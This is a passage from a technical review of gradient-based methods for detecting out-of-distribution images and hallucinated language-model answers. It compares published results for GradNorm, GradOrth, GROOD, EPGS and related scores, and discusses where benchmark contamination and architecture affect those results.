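The reasoning is that updates to a layer always lie in the span of that layer's inputs, so a gradient with little length in the main training directions has little in common with the training data. Behpour and colleagues illustrate this with the angle between the gradient and the subspace spanned by those directions, but the GradOrth score is the projected length, which can rank gradients differently. If the subspace is the first axis, the gradient (3, 0) lies entirely inside it and scores 3, while (6, 8) lies mostly outside it and scores 6, so (6, 8) counts as more familiar. The weighted Fisher score would usually rank (3, 0) as more familiar, because it penalizes length outside the training directions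 instead of rewarding length inside them.

The table compares GradOrth with GradNorm, ASH-S, and a version of GradOrth that skips the SVD. ASH-S removes most of an image's activations and scales up the rest before computing the energy score. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 and the CIFAR network is a DenseNet-101. Each figure averages the published results across the OOD collections, because the paper's own averages for GradOrth on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (18.57% and 12.34%) do not match those results.

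| Detector | ImageNet: FPR95 | AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4% | 0.862 | 26.6% | 68.5% |
| GradNorm | 40.3% | 0.873 | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 0.951 | 15.1% | 41.4% |
| GradOrth without SVD | 32.7% | 0.907 | 18.8% | 41.4% |
| GradOrth | 18.9% | 0.959 | 12.0% | 33.4% |

GradOrth more than halves GradNorm's FPR95 on ImageNet. The version without SVD is a more useful comparison because it should be close to a plain L2 norm. It projects onto the whole span of the sampled features, and on ImageNet, 10,000 sampled vectors with 2,048 entries each should span nearly every direction. Using SVD to select the main directions lowers the FPR95 by almost 14 points, which supports the view that the training data add information a norm lacks.

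Two details make that comparison harder to trust. First, Huang and colleagues found that the L2 norm did far worse than the L1 norm on another ImageNet network, yet here the version without SVD beats GradNorm, which uses L1. Second, the threshold has an odd effect. On CIFAR-100, keeping 80%, 90% or 97% of the squared length gives an FPR95 between 33.4% and 33.5%, while keeping all of it gives 41.4%. Nearly all the benefit would then have to come from discarding the last 3%. That is possible if unfamiliar images have unusually large components in those directions, but the paper does not examine it.

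Using the gradients of all layers raises the FPR95 on ImageNet from 18.9% to 20.4%, so the earlier layers again fail to help.

The gains shrink when the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, GradOrth detects CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.903, against 0.882 for the Mahalanobis score. When the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images, GradOrth reaches 0.769, slightly below the 0.771 of the maximum softmax probability. Behpour and colleagues also trained a network on photographs from half the classes of DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. GradOrth scored 0.965 on quick drawings of the same classes and 0.793 on photographs of the other classes, so it detects a change of style better than a new kind of object. The maximum softmax probability does too, but by a smaller margin (0.788 against 0.751).

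### Whether GradOrth needs the gradient

GradNorm's factorization carries over to GradOrth, because the projection acts only on h. If u is the uniform distribution and the columns of S are the retained directions, then

GradOrth = ‖p − u‖₂ · ‖Sᵀh‖₂

The GradOrth score is a measure of confidence multiplied by the length of the projected feature vector. Behpour and colleagues write the gradient as a product, but do not conclude that a forward pass is enough to compute the score. The only thing GradOrth adds to an L2 version of GradNorm is S, which comes from the training features.

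Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) note in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that GradOrth has a similar motivation to detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA). These detectors use such feature statistics openly, measuring how much of a feature vector lies outside the main training directions. The paper's table gives results for two of them, NRE and CoRP, on the same four ImageNet test collections. It omits GradOrth, but its figures for ReAct and ASH-S are identical to those in the *GradOrth* paper, so the results should be comparable.

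| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CoRP, features only | 48.6% | 0.875 |
| CoRP with logits | 32.7% | 0.926 |
| GradOrth | 18.9% | 0.959 |
| NRE with activation shaping | 18.7% | 0.958 |
| CoRP with activation shaping | 17.7% | 0.960 |
| ActSub | 15.1% | 0.967 |

Activation shaping means clipping, removing or rescaling activations before the last layer, as ASH-S does. GradOrth performs about as well as the PCA methods that use activation shaping and much better than those that don't. GradOrth is itself a product of confidence and a feature statistic, so its lead over CoRP with logits comes from a better way of combining the two, not from using gradients.

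Zöngür and colleagues' method, ActSub, takes its directions from the last layer's weight matrix instead of the training features. It separates directions that strongly affect the classifier's output from those that barely affect it, and scores the two groups differently. Replacing these directions with PCA directions lowered the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.804 on near-OOD images and from 0.970 to 0.962 on far-OOD images. The directions in which training features vary most are therefore not always the best reference.

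### Low-dimensional gradients

Wu and colleagues use gradients from the whole network, so the last-layer algebra does not settle the matter for them. They avoid having to supply a label by differentiating the energy score, which gives

∇E = −Σ_k p_k ∇f_k

Unlike the gradient of the log-probability, this gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. The method subtracts the mean gradient over the training data and divides each entry by its standard deviation over the same data. The squared length of the result has the same form as the weighted score, with a diagonal matrix of variances in place of F_train. The paper omits the division for two of its four CIFAR-10 networks because it produced too many infinite values. This presumably happened because the gradients for some parameters had zero variance and the method has no λ.

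They then project the gradient onto the main directions of the training gradients, which reduces it to a few hundred or a thousand numbers. They find these directions by PCA or, with less computation, use the average gradient of each class, as GradPCA also does. A standard detector then runs on the reduced gradients.

One of their measurements is direct evidence for this view. Using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a subspace of 200 PCA directions, they divided the length of the part of each gradient outside the subspace by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio averaged 0.08 for new CIFAR-10 images and 0.87 for images of house numbers from SVHN, so the gradients of the unfamiliar images lay mostly outside the training directions.

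The method discards the part of the gradient outside the subspace. Wu and colleagues think such a residual takes too much computation to use as a score, but for perpendicular directions its squared length is the squared length of the full gradient minus that of the projection, and the method already computes both vectors. The residual is essentially the SCOD-style score for very small λ, and Wu and colleagues' averages suggest that it would have been worth testing as a detector.

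Their main experiments make the comparison needed here by running the same detectors on features and on gradients. But several of the gradient versions add a linear classifier trained on the gradients, or clip only some of the dimensions. The nearest-neighbor detector (KNN), which scores an image by its distance to the k-th nearest training example, needs no such changes. The table shows its averages over the four ImageNet test collections.

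| Network | Features: FPR95 | AUROC | Gradients: FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 0.853 | 43.4% | 0.876 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 86.5% | 0.510 | 65.3% | 0.822 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.9% | 0.471 | 70.0% | 0.741 |
| ViT-B/16 | 60.4% | 0.841 | 56.3% | 0.845 |

Gradients do better than features with every network, though two of the largest gains are over feature scores that are no better than guessing. On the vision transformer (ViT), where the feature version works properly, the AUROCs are nearly equal. For Mahalanobis distance, the other detector that needed no changes, the AUROC on the ResNet fell from 0.641 with features to 0.493 with gradients.

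The main result is less convincing. With ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, using gradients instead of features lowers the ResNet-50's average FPR95 from 30.7% to 23.0%. But this average includes an FPR95 of 0.00% on Places. On SUN, another collection of scenes, gradients score 45.3%, much worse than the 24.1% for features, and none of the other networks comes near zero on Places. Wu and colleagues take the perfect score as a sign of a large difference in gradient space, but a difference in how the image files were prepared would also explain it. Without Places, features do slightly better, at 29.8% against 30.7% for gradients.

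On CIFAR-10, KNN on ResNet-18 gradients reaches an FPR95 of 21.6% and an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 27.6% and 0.958 for KNN on features. The Mahalanobis score on features nearly matches the gradients, at 22.3% and 0.963. Little of the gradients' advantage remains once the feature-space method uses similar training statistics. Wu and colleagues compare their method with the plain norm only in a bar chart. On ImageNet, they report an AUROC 5.24 points higher than the best of GradNorm, ODIN and ViM (a detector that combines a feature residual with the energy score).

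The method requires considerable computation and storage. Finding the 200 PCA directions for CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics cards. Computing class averages instead took about 20 seconds, but gave an FPR95 of 39.1% with KNN, worse than KNN on features. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used only class averages, which took 45 minutes. Storing 1,000 directions for a ResNet-50 takes about 100 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and they suggest splitting the subspace across several cards. Checking one image takes about 0.7 seconds, nearly all of it for the backward pass.

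A related family of methods called GradVec keeps the gradient vector itself. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradVec as using the gradient as a sparse representation of the input, on the argument that it is more informative for recognizing unknown samples.

### GROOD

*GROOD*, which appeared in 2023 and in a revised version in 2025, builds its artificial reference point from the training data. The method first finds the average feature vector of each training class. It then creates OOD-like features by mixing each training image's early activations with the average for its second most likely class, and averages the results into an OOD prototype c. The logits for a feature vector h are its negative distances to all these points. The gradient with respect to c is

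p_ood(h) · (h − c)/‖h − c‖

where p_ood is the softmax probability assigned to the prototype. The length of this gradient is just p_ood, and its direction is the direction from c to h. The final score is the distance to the nearest gradient from the training data.

In the method's own tests on CIFAR-10, using only the distance to an artificial prototype gives an AUROC of 0.799 on near-OOD images and 0.843 on far-OOD images. The L1 norm of the gradient alone gives 0.894 and 0.924, and comparing the full vector with training gradients raises these to 0.912 and 0.938. The comparison therefore adds about 0.01 to 0.02, but this gain is over a norm that already depends on the class averages rather than a plain gradient norm.

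The next table compares the method with GradNorm and with KNN on features, which also searches the training data for the nearest match. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

| Training data | GradNorm | KNN on features | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.912 / 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.789 / 0.844 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.834 / 0.922 |
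| ImageNet-1K | 0.730 / 0.903 | 0.711 / 0.902 | 0.789 / 0.948 |

KNN on features already achieves most of GROOD's improvement over GradNorm on the first three collections. GROOD clearly outperforms KNN only on ImageNet-1K, where it gains 0.078 on near-OOD images. Even that gain comes from a transformation of the features, because the gradient is an exact function of h and the prototypes.

The position of the prototype strongly affects detection. When the researchers built it from 100 images of the OOD test collection, the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 0.789 to 0.910, but a user who had those images would already know what to look for. On the same benchmark, Zöngür and colleagues report near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.970 for ActSub, which builds its subspaces without gradients or examples of unfamiliar images.

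## Whether gradient norms detect unfamiliar images on independent benchmarks

Most detection scores in the earlier sections come from researchers who were proposing or attacking a particular method and who also chose the networks and the unfamiliar images. OpenOOD is a benchmark project that tests many groups' detectors under one set of rules. On its leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), its researchers count more than 100 papers in six years and say that test setups vary too much to tell which approaches work.

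### GradNorm on OpenOOD

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods on four sets of familiar images. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet (ImageNet-1K), they used a public ResNet-50. They tuned settings on validation images whose classes do not appear in the test, and they excluded two popular collections whose images contain obvious artifacts.

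For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

GradNorm is the only parameter gradient norm in the comparison, so OpenOOD does not test the Fisher trace or norms that use the predicted class. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

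| Familiar data | GradNorm | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.887 / 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.750 / 0.817 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.787 / 0.913 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.730 / 0.903 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.721 / 0.927 |

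GradNorm does worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is far-OOD detection on ImageNet-1K, the setting closest to where Huang and colleagues introduced GradNorm. It ranks sixth there among the 19 detectors that work on an already trained network, well behind the best, the activation-shaping method ASH, which scores 0.957.

GradNorm does surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10. It has the second-lowest near-OOD score of 20 such detectors, and the three training runs differ far too little for chance to explain this. With another CIFAR-10 network, Igoe and colleagues had measured AUROCs above 0.9 on both house numbers and handwritten digits. OpenOOD's far-OOD group includes both kinds of image, yet GradNorm averages only 0.576 on that group. A reversed sign can't explain the low average either, because flipping it would lower the average further.

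### Test images that contain familiar objects

These benchmarks count some correct answers as mistakes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) searched 400 random images from each of the OOD collections usually used with ImageNet for objects from its 1,000 classes.

| Collection | Images with an ImageNet object | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | GradNorm's original test |
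| SSB-hard | 41.6% | OpenOOD, near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Both |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | OpenOOD, far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Both |

Sometimes the categories overlap, as with the hayfield category in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose a detector treats every image containing an ImageNet object as familiar and its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. It would accept about 57% of Places (0.95 × 59.5%) even if it rejected every other image, and its AUROC there could not exceed about 0.70. But Zöngür and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.6% and an AUROC of 0.944 on Places for ActSub. A detector can only score that well by rejecting many images that contain ImageNet objects. Wu and colleagues reported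 an FPR95 of 0.00% on Places with gradients, which is even harder to accept as evidence of good detection because their detector rejected all of those images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images from four collections and retested two detectors, the Mahalanobis score and MSP, on a vision transformer. FPR95 fell for both, and it fell further for the Mahalanobis score on every collection. On Places, it fell by 26.3 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and 19.6 for MSP. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the detectors.

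They did not test GradNorm, so it is unknown how much cleaning would improve its results. It probably has the same problem as MSP, because both give higher scores to confident predictions. In one of their examples, the transformer confidently recognizes a pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counts this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and gives a low probability, which the benchmark counts as correctly detecting an unfamiliar image.

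To avoid the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. Many detectors did not consistently beat MSP on it. The relative Mahalanobis score improved on MSP most reliably, and did so on most of the networks they tried. It subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on a much stronger network, EVA02-L. Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length, has the best FPR95 on both NINCO (16.9%) and a new collection of 655 images (65.0%). Gradient norms do not rank first on either collection, or on two others designed to avoid contamination.

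### Newer architectures

*DAVIS* proposes a way to enrich the features that detectors use. Its comparison includes GradNorm on two newer ImageNet networks, Swin-B, which is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, which is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The researchers used the official settings for the older methods, but they had more reason to get good results from their own. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O. The ViM figures come from an earlier paper.

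| Detector | Swin-B: FPR95 | AUROC | ConvNeXt-B: FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.3% | 0.818 | 78.1% | 0.743 |
| Energy | 78.5% | 0.625 | 50.3% | 0.873 |
| ASH-S | 99.5% | 0.165 | 54.5% | 0.860 |
| ViM | 59.7% | 0.856 | 52.4% | 0.878 |
| GradNorm | 75.7% | 0.822 | 94.8% | 0.396 |

On Swin-B, GradNorm matches MSP in AUROC but accepts many more unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. On ConvNeXt-B it is worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.199 on textures. Reversing the score's sign would improve the result on textures but worsen the one on iNaturalist, where the AUROC is 0.540.

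Other detectors also depend heavily on the architecture. ASH-S, one of the best methods on a ResNet-50, almost always ranks images the wrong way round on Swin-B. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on transformers, and they suspect that most existing detectors suit convolutional networks better. That can't fully explain GradNorm's results, because ConvNeXt-B is convolutional.

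A more specific explanation is possible, though *DAVIS* does not test it. ConvNeXt normalizes the feature vector just before the last layer, which keeps its L2 length roughly constant. GradNorm measures feature size with the L1 norm, which for a fixed L2 length is larger when many activations are moderate than when a few are very high. Feature size would then mostly reflect how evenly the activations are spread. If unfamiliar images activate ConvNeXt's features more evenly than familiar ones do, they would get larger scores and GradNorm would accept them as familiar.

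*DAVIS* cites GradOrth but does not rerun it, and OpenOOD v1.5 does not include it, so neither provides an independent check on the results that Behpour and colleagues report for their method.

### The effect of training

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B differ from older ResNets in both their design and how people usually train them. Zhang and colleagues better isolate the effect of training by comparing several versions of the same ResNet-50 trained with different data augmentation. Data augmentation alters training images to make a network more robust.

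These results use OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, which counts blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes as familiar. The table again gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs.

| Augmentation | Maximum softmax probability | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.608 / 0.723 | 0.627 / 0.835 |
| AugMix | 0.631 / 0.746 | 0.671 / 0.813 |
| RandAugment | 0.614 / 0.721 | 0.633 / 0.761 |
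| PixMix | 0.625 / 0.735 | 0.611 / 0.700 |

Changing only the augmentation lowers GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.700 but barely changes MSP's. With PixMix, GradNorm goes from well ahead of MSP to slightly behind it. This is direct evidence that the training recipe affects GradNorm's performance, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether feature size, confidence or both caused the change.

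This setting is also the most favorable to GradNorm. With standard training, adding the altered familiar images lowers GradNorm's AUROC by 0.10 on near-OOD and 0.07 on far-OOD, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 for MSP. GradNorm therefore beats MSP on both groups, whereas without the altered images it beats MSP only on far-OOD.

### The number of classes

GradNorm is the product of confidence and feature size, and the number of classes could affect how much each factor contributes. A ten-class network that is right 95% of the time gives its top class a probability near one for most familiar images. Suppose this probability is 0.999 for one image and 0.95 for another, with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes. MSP ranks the first image as more familiar, however small the gap. In GradNorm, the confidence factors are 1.80 and 1.70, so the second image scores higher if its features are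 6% larger.

A 1,000-class network's confidence usually varies more from image to image. If its confidence is 0.9 on one image and 0.4 on another, the factors are 1.80 and 0.80, and the second image would need features more than twice as large to score higher than the first.

By this reasoning, GradNorm on CIFAR-10 measures little besides feature size. Its near-chance result would then mean that feature size hardly separates familiar from unfamiliar images in OpenOOD's networks, although it separated them well in the network Igoe and colleagues used.

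OpenOOD's figures fit the idea. Its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks share an architecture and training schedule, and are tested on the same far-OOD collections. GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC rises from 0.576 with ten classes to 0.691 with 100, while MSP's falls from 0.907 to 0.778. But the training images also differ, and accuracy drops from 95% to 77%, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

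*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested feature size more directly, without gradients. One version of the method caps each feature activation at a fixed value, then multiplies the energy score by the sum of the results, which is essentially the L1 norm of the capped activations. This version lowers the average FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, and also helps on the three other ImageNet networks tested.

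Multiplying a score by capped feature size also lowers FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, from 35.5% to 24.9%. GradNorm failed on the same architecture in OpenOOD, so feature size can help on some CIFAR-10 networks. The cap may explain part of the difference. Hassan and colleagues added it because some unfamiliar images cause abnormally high activations, which GradNorm counts in full. The two tests also use different OOD collections and multiply feature size by different scores, and no experiment in the paper applies the cap to GradNorm.

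### Images that resemble the training classes

GradNorm has a lower near-OOD AUROC than MSP on all four OpenOOD benchmarks. A likely reason is that the network classifies near-OOD images as members of a class it was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of photographs of donuts, often classifying them as bagels. If an unfamiliar image produces almost the same features and probabilities as a familiar one, its last-layer gradient is almost the same too.

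Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, suggest a geometry in which feature norms could still help. Late in training, the features of each class often cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages lie at similar distances from the overall center. They argue that unfamiliar images similar to several classes tend to fall between these clusters. In their idealized geometry, the point halfway between two class averages is only about 0.7 times as far from the center as the averages are.

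But the features of a fur seal image would not be shorter if they fell inside the sea lion cluster. GradNorm also measures features from zero, not from the center. Wang and colleagues mix features from different classes and train the network to make the mixtures shorter, rather than relying on ordinary training to produce the gap. They report better detection than earlier methods that leave the network unchanged.

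Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is hard partly because of the benchmark itself. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, so near-OOD scores are lower partly by definition. Contamination lowers them further, because 41.6% of SSB-hard images show ImageNet objects. A detector that treated those images as familiar could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.79 on SSB-hard.

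### What to expect on a new classifier

GradNorm is most likely to work well on a conventional convolutional network trained in the standard way on hundreds of classes, when the unfamiliar images look nothing like those classes. It can then realistically reach an AUROC of around 0.9 and may well beat MSP. With about ten classes, a newer architecture or heavy augmentation, its performance could range from respectable to worse than chance. For images that resemble the training classes, MSP is the safer choice and needs no gradient.

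A user without OOD examples can test a detector on artificial ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 simple tests, including plain black, white and gray images, and suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Sophisticated detectors often fail. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, both the Mahalanobis score and ViM accepted every black image, while MSP accepted none. GradNorm also depends on the features, so it could fail in the same way.

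Passing such tests is weaker evidence. Müller and Hein found that artificial noise and natural unfamiliar images differ in feature size, so GradNorm could reject the noise and still accept unfamiliar photographs.

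## Whether gradient norms identify hard inputs and wrong answers

A detector that rejects every unfamiliar image may still miss a network's mistakes on familiar ones. Researchers have also used gradients to find training images that are hard for a network to learn, and to predict which of a language model's answers are wrong. They know the correct labels for training images, which makes the gradients far more informative than they can be at test time.

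### Difficulty scores for training images

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite introduced two such scores, GraNd and EL2N, in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021). They wanted to shrink a training set by removing the examples that contribute least. GraNd is the L2 norm of the loss gradient for one example under its true label y, averaged over several networks that start from different random weights:

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇_θ log p_y‖₂

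If this norm is small, removing the example hardly changes what a training step does to the loss on any other example. EL2N keeps only the error in the probabilities:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p − e_y‖₂

where e_y again marks the true label. It approximates GraNd when the gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular and similar in length from one example to the next, and it needs no gradient.

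Both scores work best with networks from early in training. By the end, a network usually fits nearly all its training labels, so the errors shrink and no longer separate the examples well. Paul and colleagues could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy by using EL2N scores from about a tenth of the way through training. Mislabeled images also score high, so a high score can mean either a hard image or a wrong label.

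More surprisingly, they also claimed that GraNd was useful at initialization, before the network had learned anything. Kirsch tried to reproduce their results in 2023. He confirmed the EL2N result and found that GraNd gave a useful signal later in training, but at initialization it chose images no better than random selection. The scores at initialization closely followed the size of the pixel values. Kirsch also found a bug in how the original software restored saved networks, which may explain the earlier result.

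Neither score can be computed for an unlabeled test image, and substituting the predicted label changes what the scores measure. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second class is correct. EL2N is 1.31 with the true label but 0.12 with the predicted one, so the misclassified image looks easy. Averaging squared EL2N over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives 1 − Σp_k², which is also the probability factor in the last-layer Fisher trace.

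Variance of Gradients (VoG), which Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker published in 2022, doesn't require a true label because it can use the predicted class instead. It takes the derivative of that class's logit with respect to each pixel, at several checkpoints saved during training. It then computes the variance of each pixel's derivative across the checkpoints, averages the variances over the pixels, and compares the result with those of other images of the same class. VoG can therefore be used on test images if the checkpoints are still available.

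Using checkpoints from late in training, Agarwal and colleagues found higher error rates on test images with high VoG, and better accuracy when they kept only the images with the lowest scores. With early checkpoints, high-VoG images instead had lower error rates, apparently because the network was still learning the easy images. They also report that VoG is useful for ranking OOD images. None of this is evidence for a gradient norm, however, because VoG measures how much derivatives vary across checkpoints. A pixel with a large derivative that stays the same at every checkpoint adds nothing to VoG. The derivatives are also taken with respect to pixels instead of parameters.

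### Why a confidently wrong answer can have a small gradient

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) sort methods of estimating a model's uncertainty into four groups, depending on whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeatedly sampled answers, the model's internal states, or the model's judgment of its own answer.

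When no reference answer is available, researchers usually compute the gradient with the model's own answer as the target. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to a wrong year and 0.001 to the right one. With the wrong year as the target, the L2 norm of the logit gradient is at most 0.014, the same bound as for a correct year with a probability of 0.99. With the right year as the target, the norm would be about 1.41. As with confidently misclassified images, the small logit gradient also scales down the gradient at every earlier layer. The gradient can still separate right from wrong answers if the logits are more sensitive to the parameters in one case than in the other.

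### A direct test of the squared norm

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, provide the most direct test. They start from the Laplace formula for the variance of an output, jᵀΣj, and assume that the parameter uncertainty Σ is the same in every direction, which leaves the squared norm of the output's gradient, ‖j‖². For an answer of T tokens, their score is

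‖∇_θ p̄‖², with p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_T)/T

where p_t is the probability of the t-th token in the answer.

Grünefeld and colleagues reject the idea that a gradient's size must be measured against the training data, for a practical reason. The training data of language models are rarely available, and they argue that estimating Σ from other text makes the score too low for inputs that resemble that text. They tested this with a small classifier of newsgroup posts. The plain norm's ranking of test posts had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the ranking obtained by estimating Σ from the full training data. When Σ came from a single topic, the correlation was 0.920 to 0.962. However, estimating Σ from a representative sample of all the topics gave more even results across topics than the plain norm, so the argument applies mainly when the available data are skewed.

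They then tried to predict which answers were wrong, using four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In the table, semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of ten sampled answers vary, and P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct. AUROC is now the probability that a wrong answer is scored as less reliable than a right one.

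| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average of p_t(1 − p_t) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The two combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The gradient norm performs close to chance on both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and a score that uses only token probabilities performs better. The researchers proposed the method themselves, which makes these poor results more credible. Adding the norm to the probability score raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054) and by 0.006 on TriviaQA, where the gain could be due to chance.

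Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the norm is informative when several answers are plausible, as on TruthfulQA, but not when a question tests memorized facts. The gap between 0.52 and 0.55 is weak evidence for this, since each figure has a standard deviation of 0.07. Results also vary by model. For Phi-4, the largest model, the norm scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA.

The relationship between the norm and correctness does not carry over between models either. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted a predictor to the norms of three models and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. For Phi-4 it was 0.37 and 0.40, so a larger norm went with correct answers more often than expected from the other models. Dividing the norm by the size of the parameters did not help. Anyone using the norm would therefore need labeled answers from the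 same model to find out whether a larger or smaller norm signals an error.

Differentiating a token's probability p instead of log p may also matter. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. If only one other token has substantial probability, the gradient of log p with respect to the logits is proportional to 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. The gradient of p is instead proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p falls below that, so a very unlikely token adds little to the score.

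### The effect of answer length

A longer answer has more tokens and therefore more gradients to add up. If g_t is the gradient for token t, the squared norm of their average is

(1/T²) · ( Σ_t ‖g_t‖² + Σ_{t≠s} g_tᵀg_s )

Suppose the token gradients all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the second sum is zero. The average gradient then has length 0.5 for an answer of 4 tokens and 0.25 for an answer of 16, while the summed gradient has length 2 and 4. The longer answer looks safer when the gradients are averaged and riskier when they are added, although the model is equally sure of every token. If the gradients all point the same way, the average has length 1 for any number of tokens, and the length of the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

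Averaging over tokens also dilutes the signal from the tokens that matter. If a model is uncertain only about a director's name, answering with the name alone gives a large average gradient. Putting the name in a full sentence adds predictable tokens with almost no gradient, which lowers the average even though the name is no more reliable. Splitting a rare name into several tokens has a similar effect, because the later tokens are often nearly certain once the first is fixed.

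Computing a separate norm for each token would avoid some of this, but it requires one backward pass per token, while the average requires only one for the whole answer. Detectors can also restrict the loss to certain tokens or use a fixed reply for every question.

### Adding noise to find confident errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, compute the loss only on the tokens that name a person, place or other entity in the answer. They target what they call "stubborn hallucinations", wrong answers that the model repeats with confidence. They expect well-learned facts to be supported by many redundant features, and confident errors to depend on memorization that a small disturbance disrupts.

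Their method, EPGS, computes the gradient for the entity over the last transformer block, the final group of attention and feed-forward layers before the output. It does this once for the original question and once after adding random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the question's tokens. The score is

S = ‖g_clean‖₂ · (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. The score is high when the original gradient is large and noise changes its direction.

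EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, with scores from 0.69 to 0.97. For the harder test, Liew and colleagues sampled five more answers to each question and kept only questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. The table compares EPGS with the best of six other methods, which use sampling, output probabilities or internal activations.

| Model and dataset | EPGS | Best other method |
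|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The gain is large on SQuAD and modest or negligible on the other two. This is still better evidence for gradients than the near-chance results for the plain squared norm.

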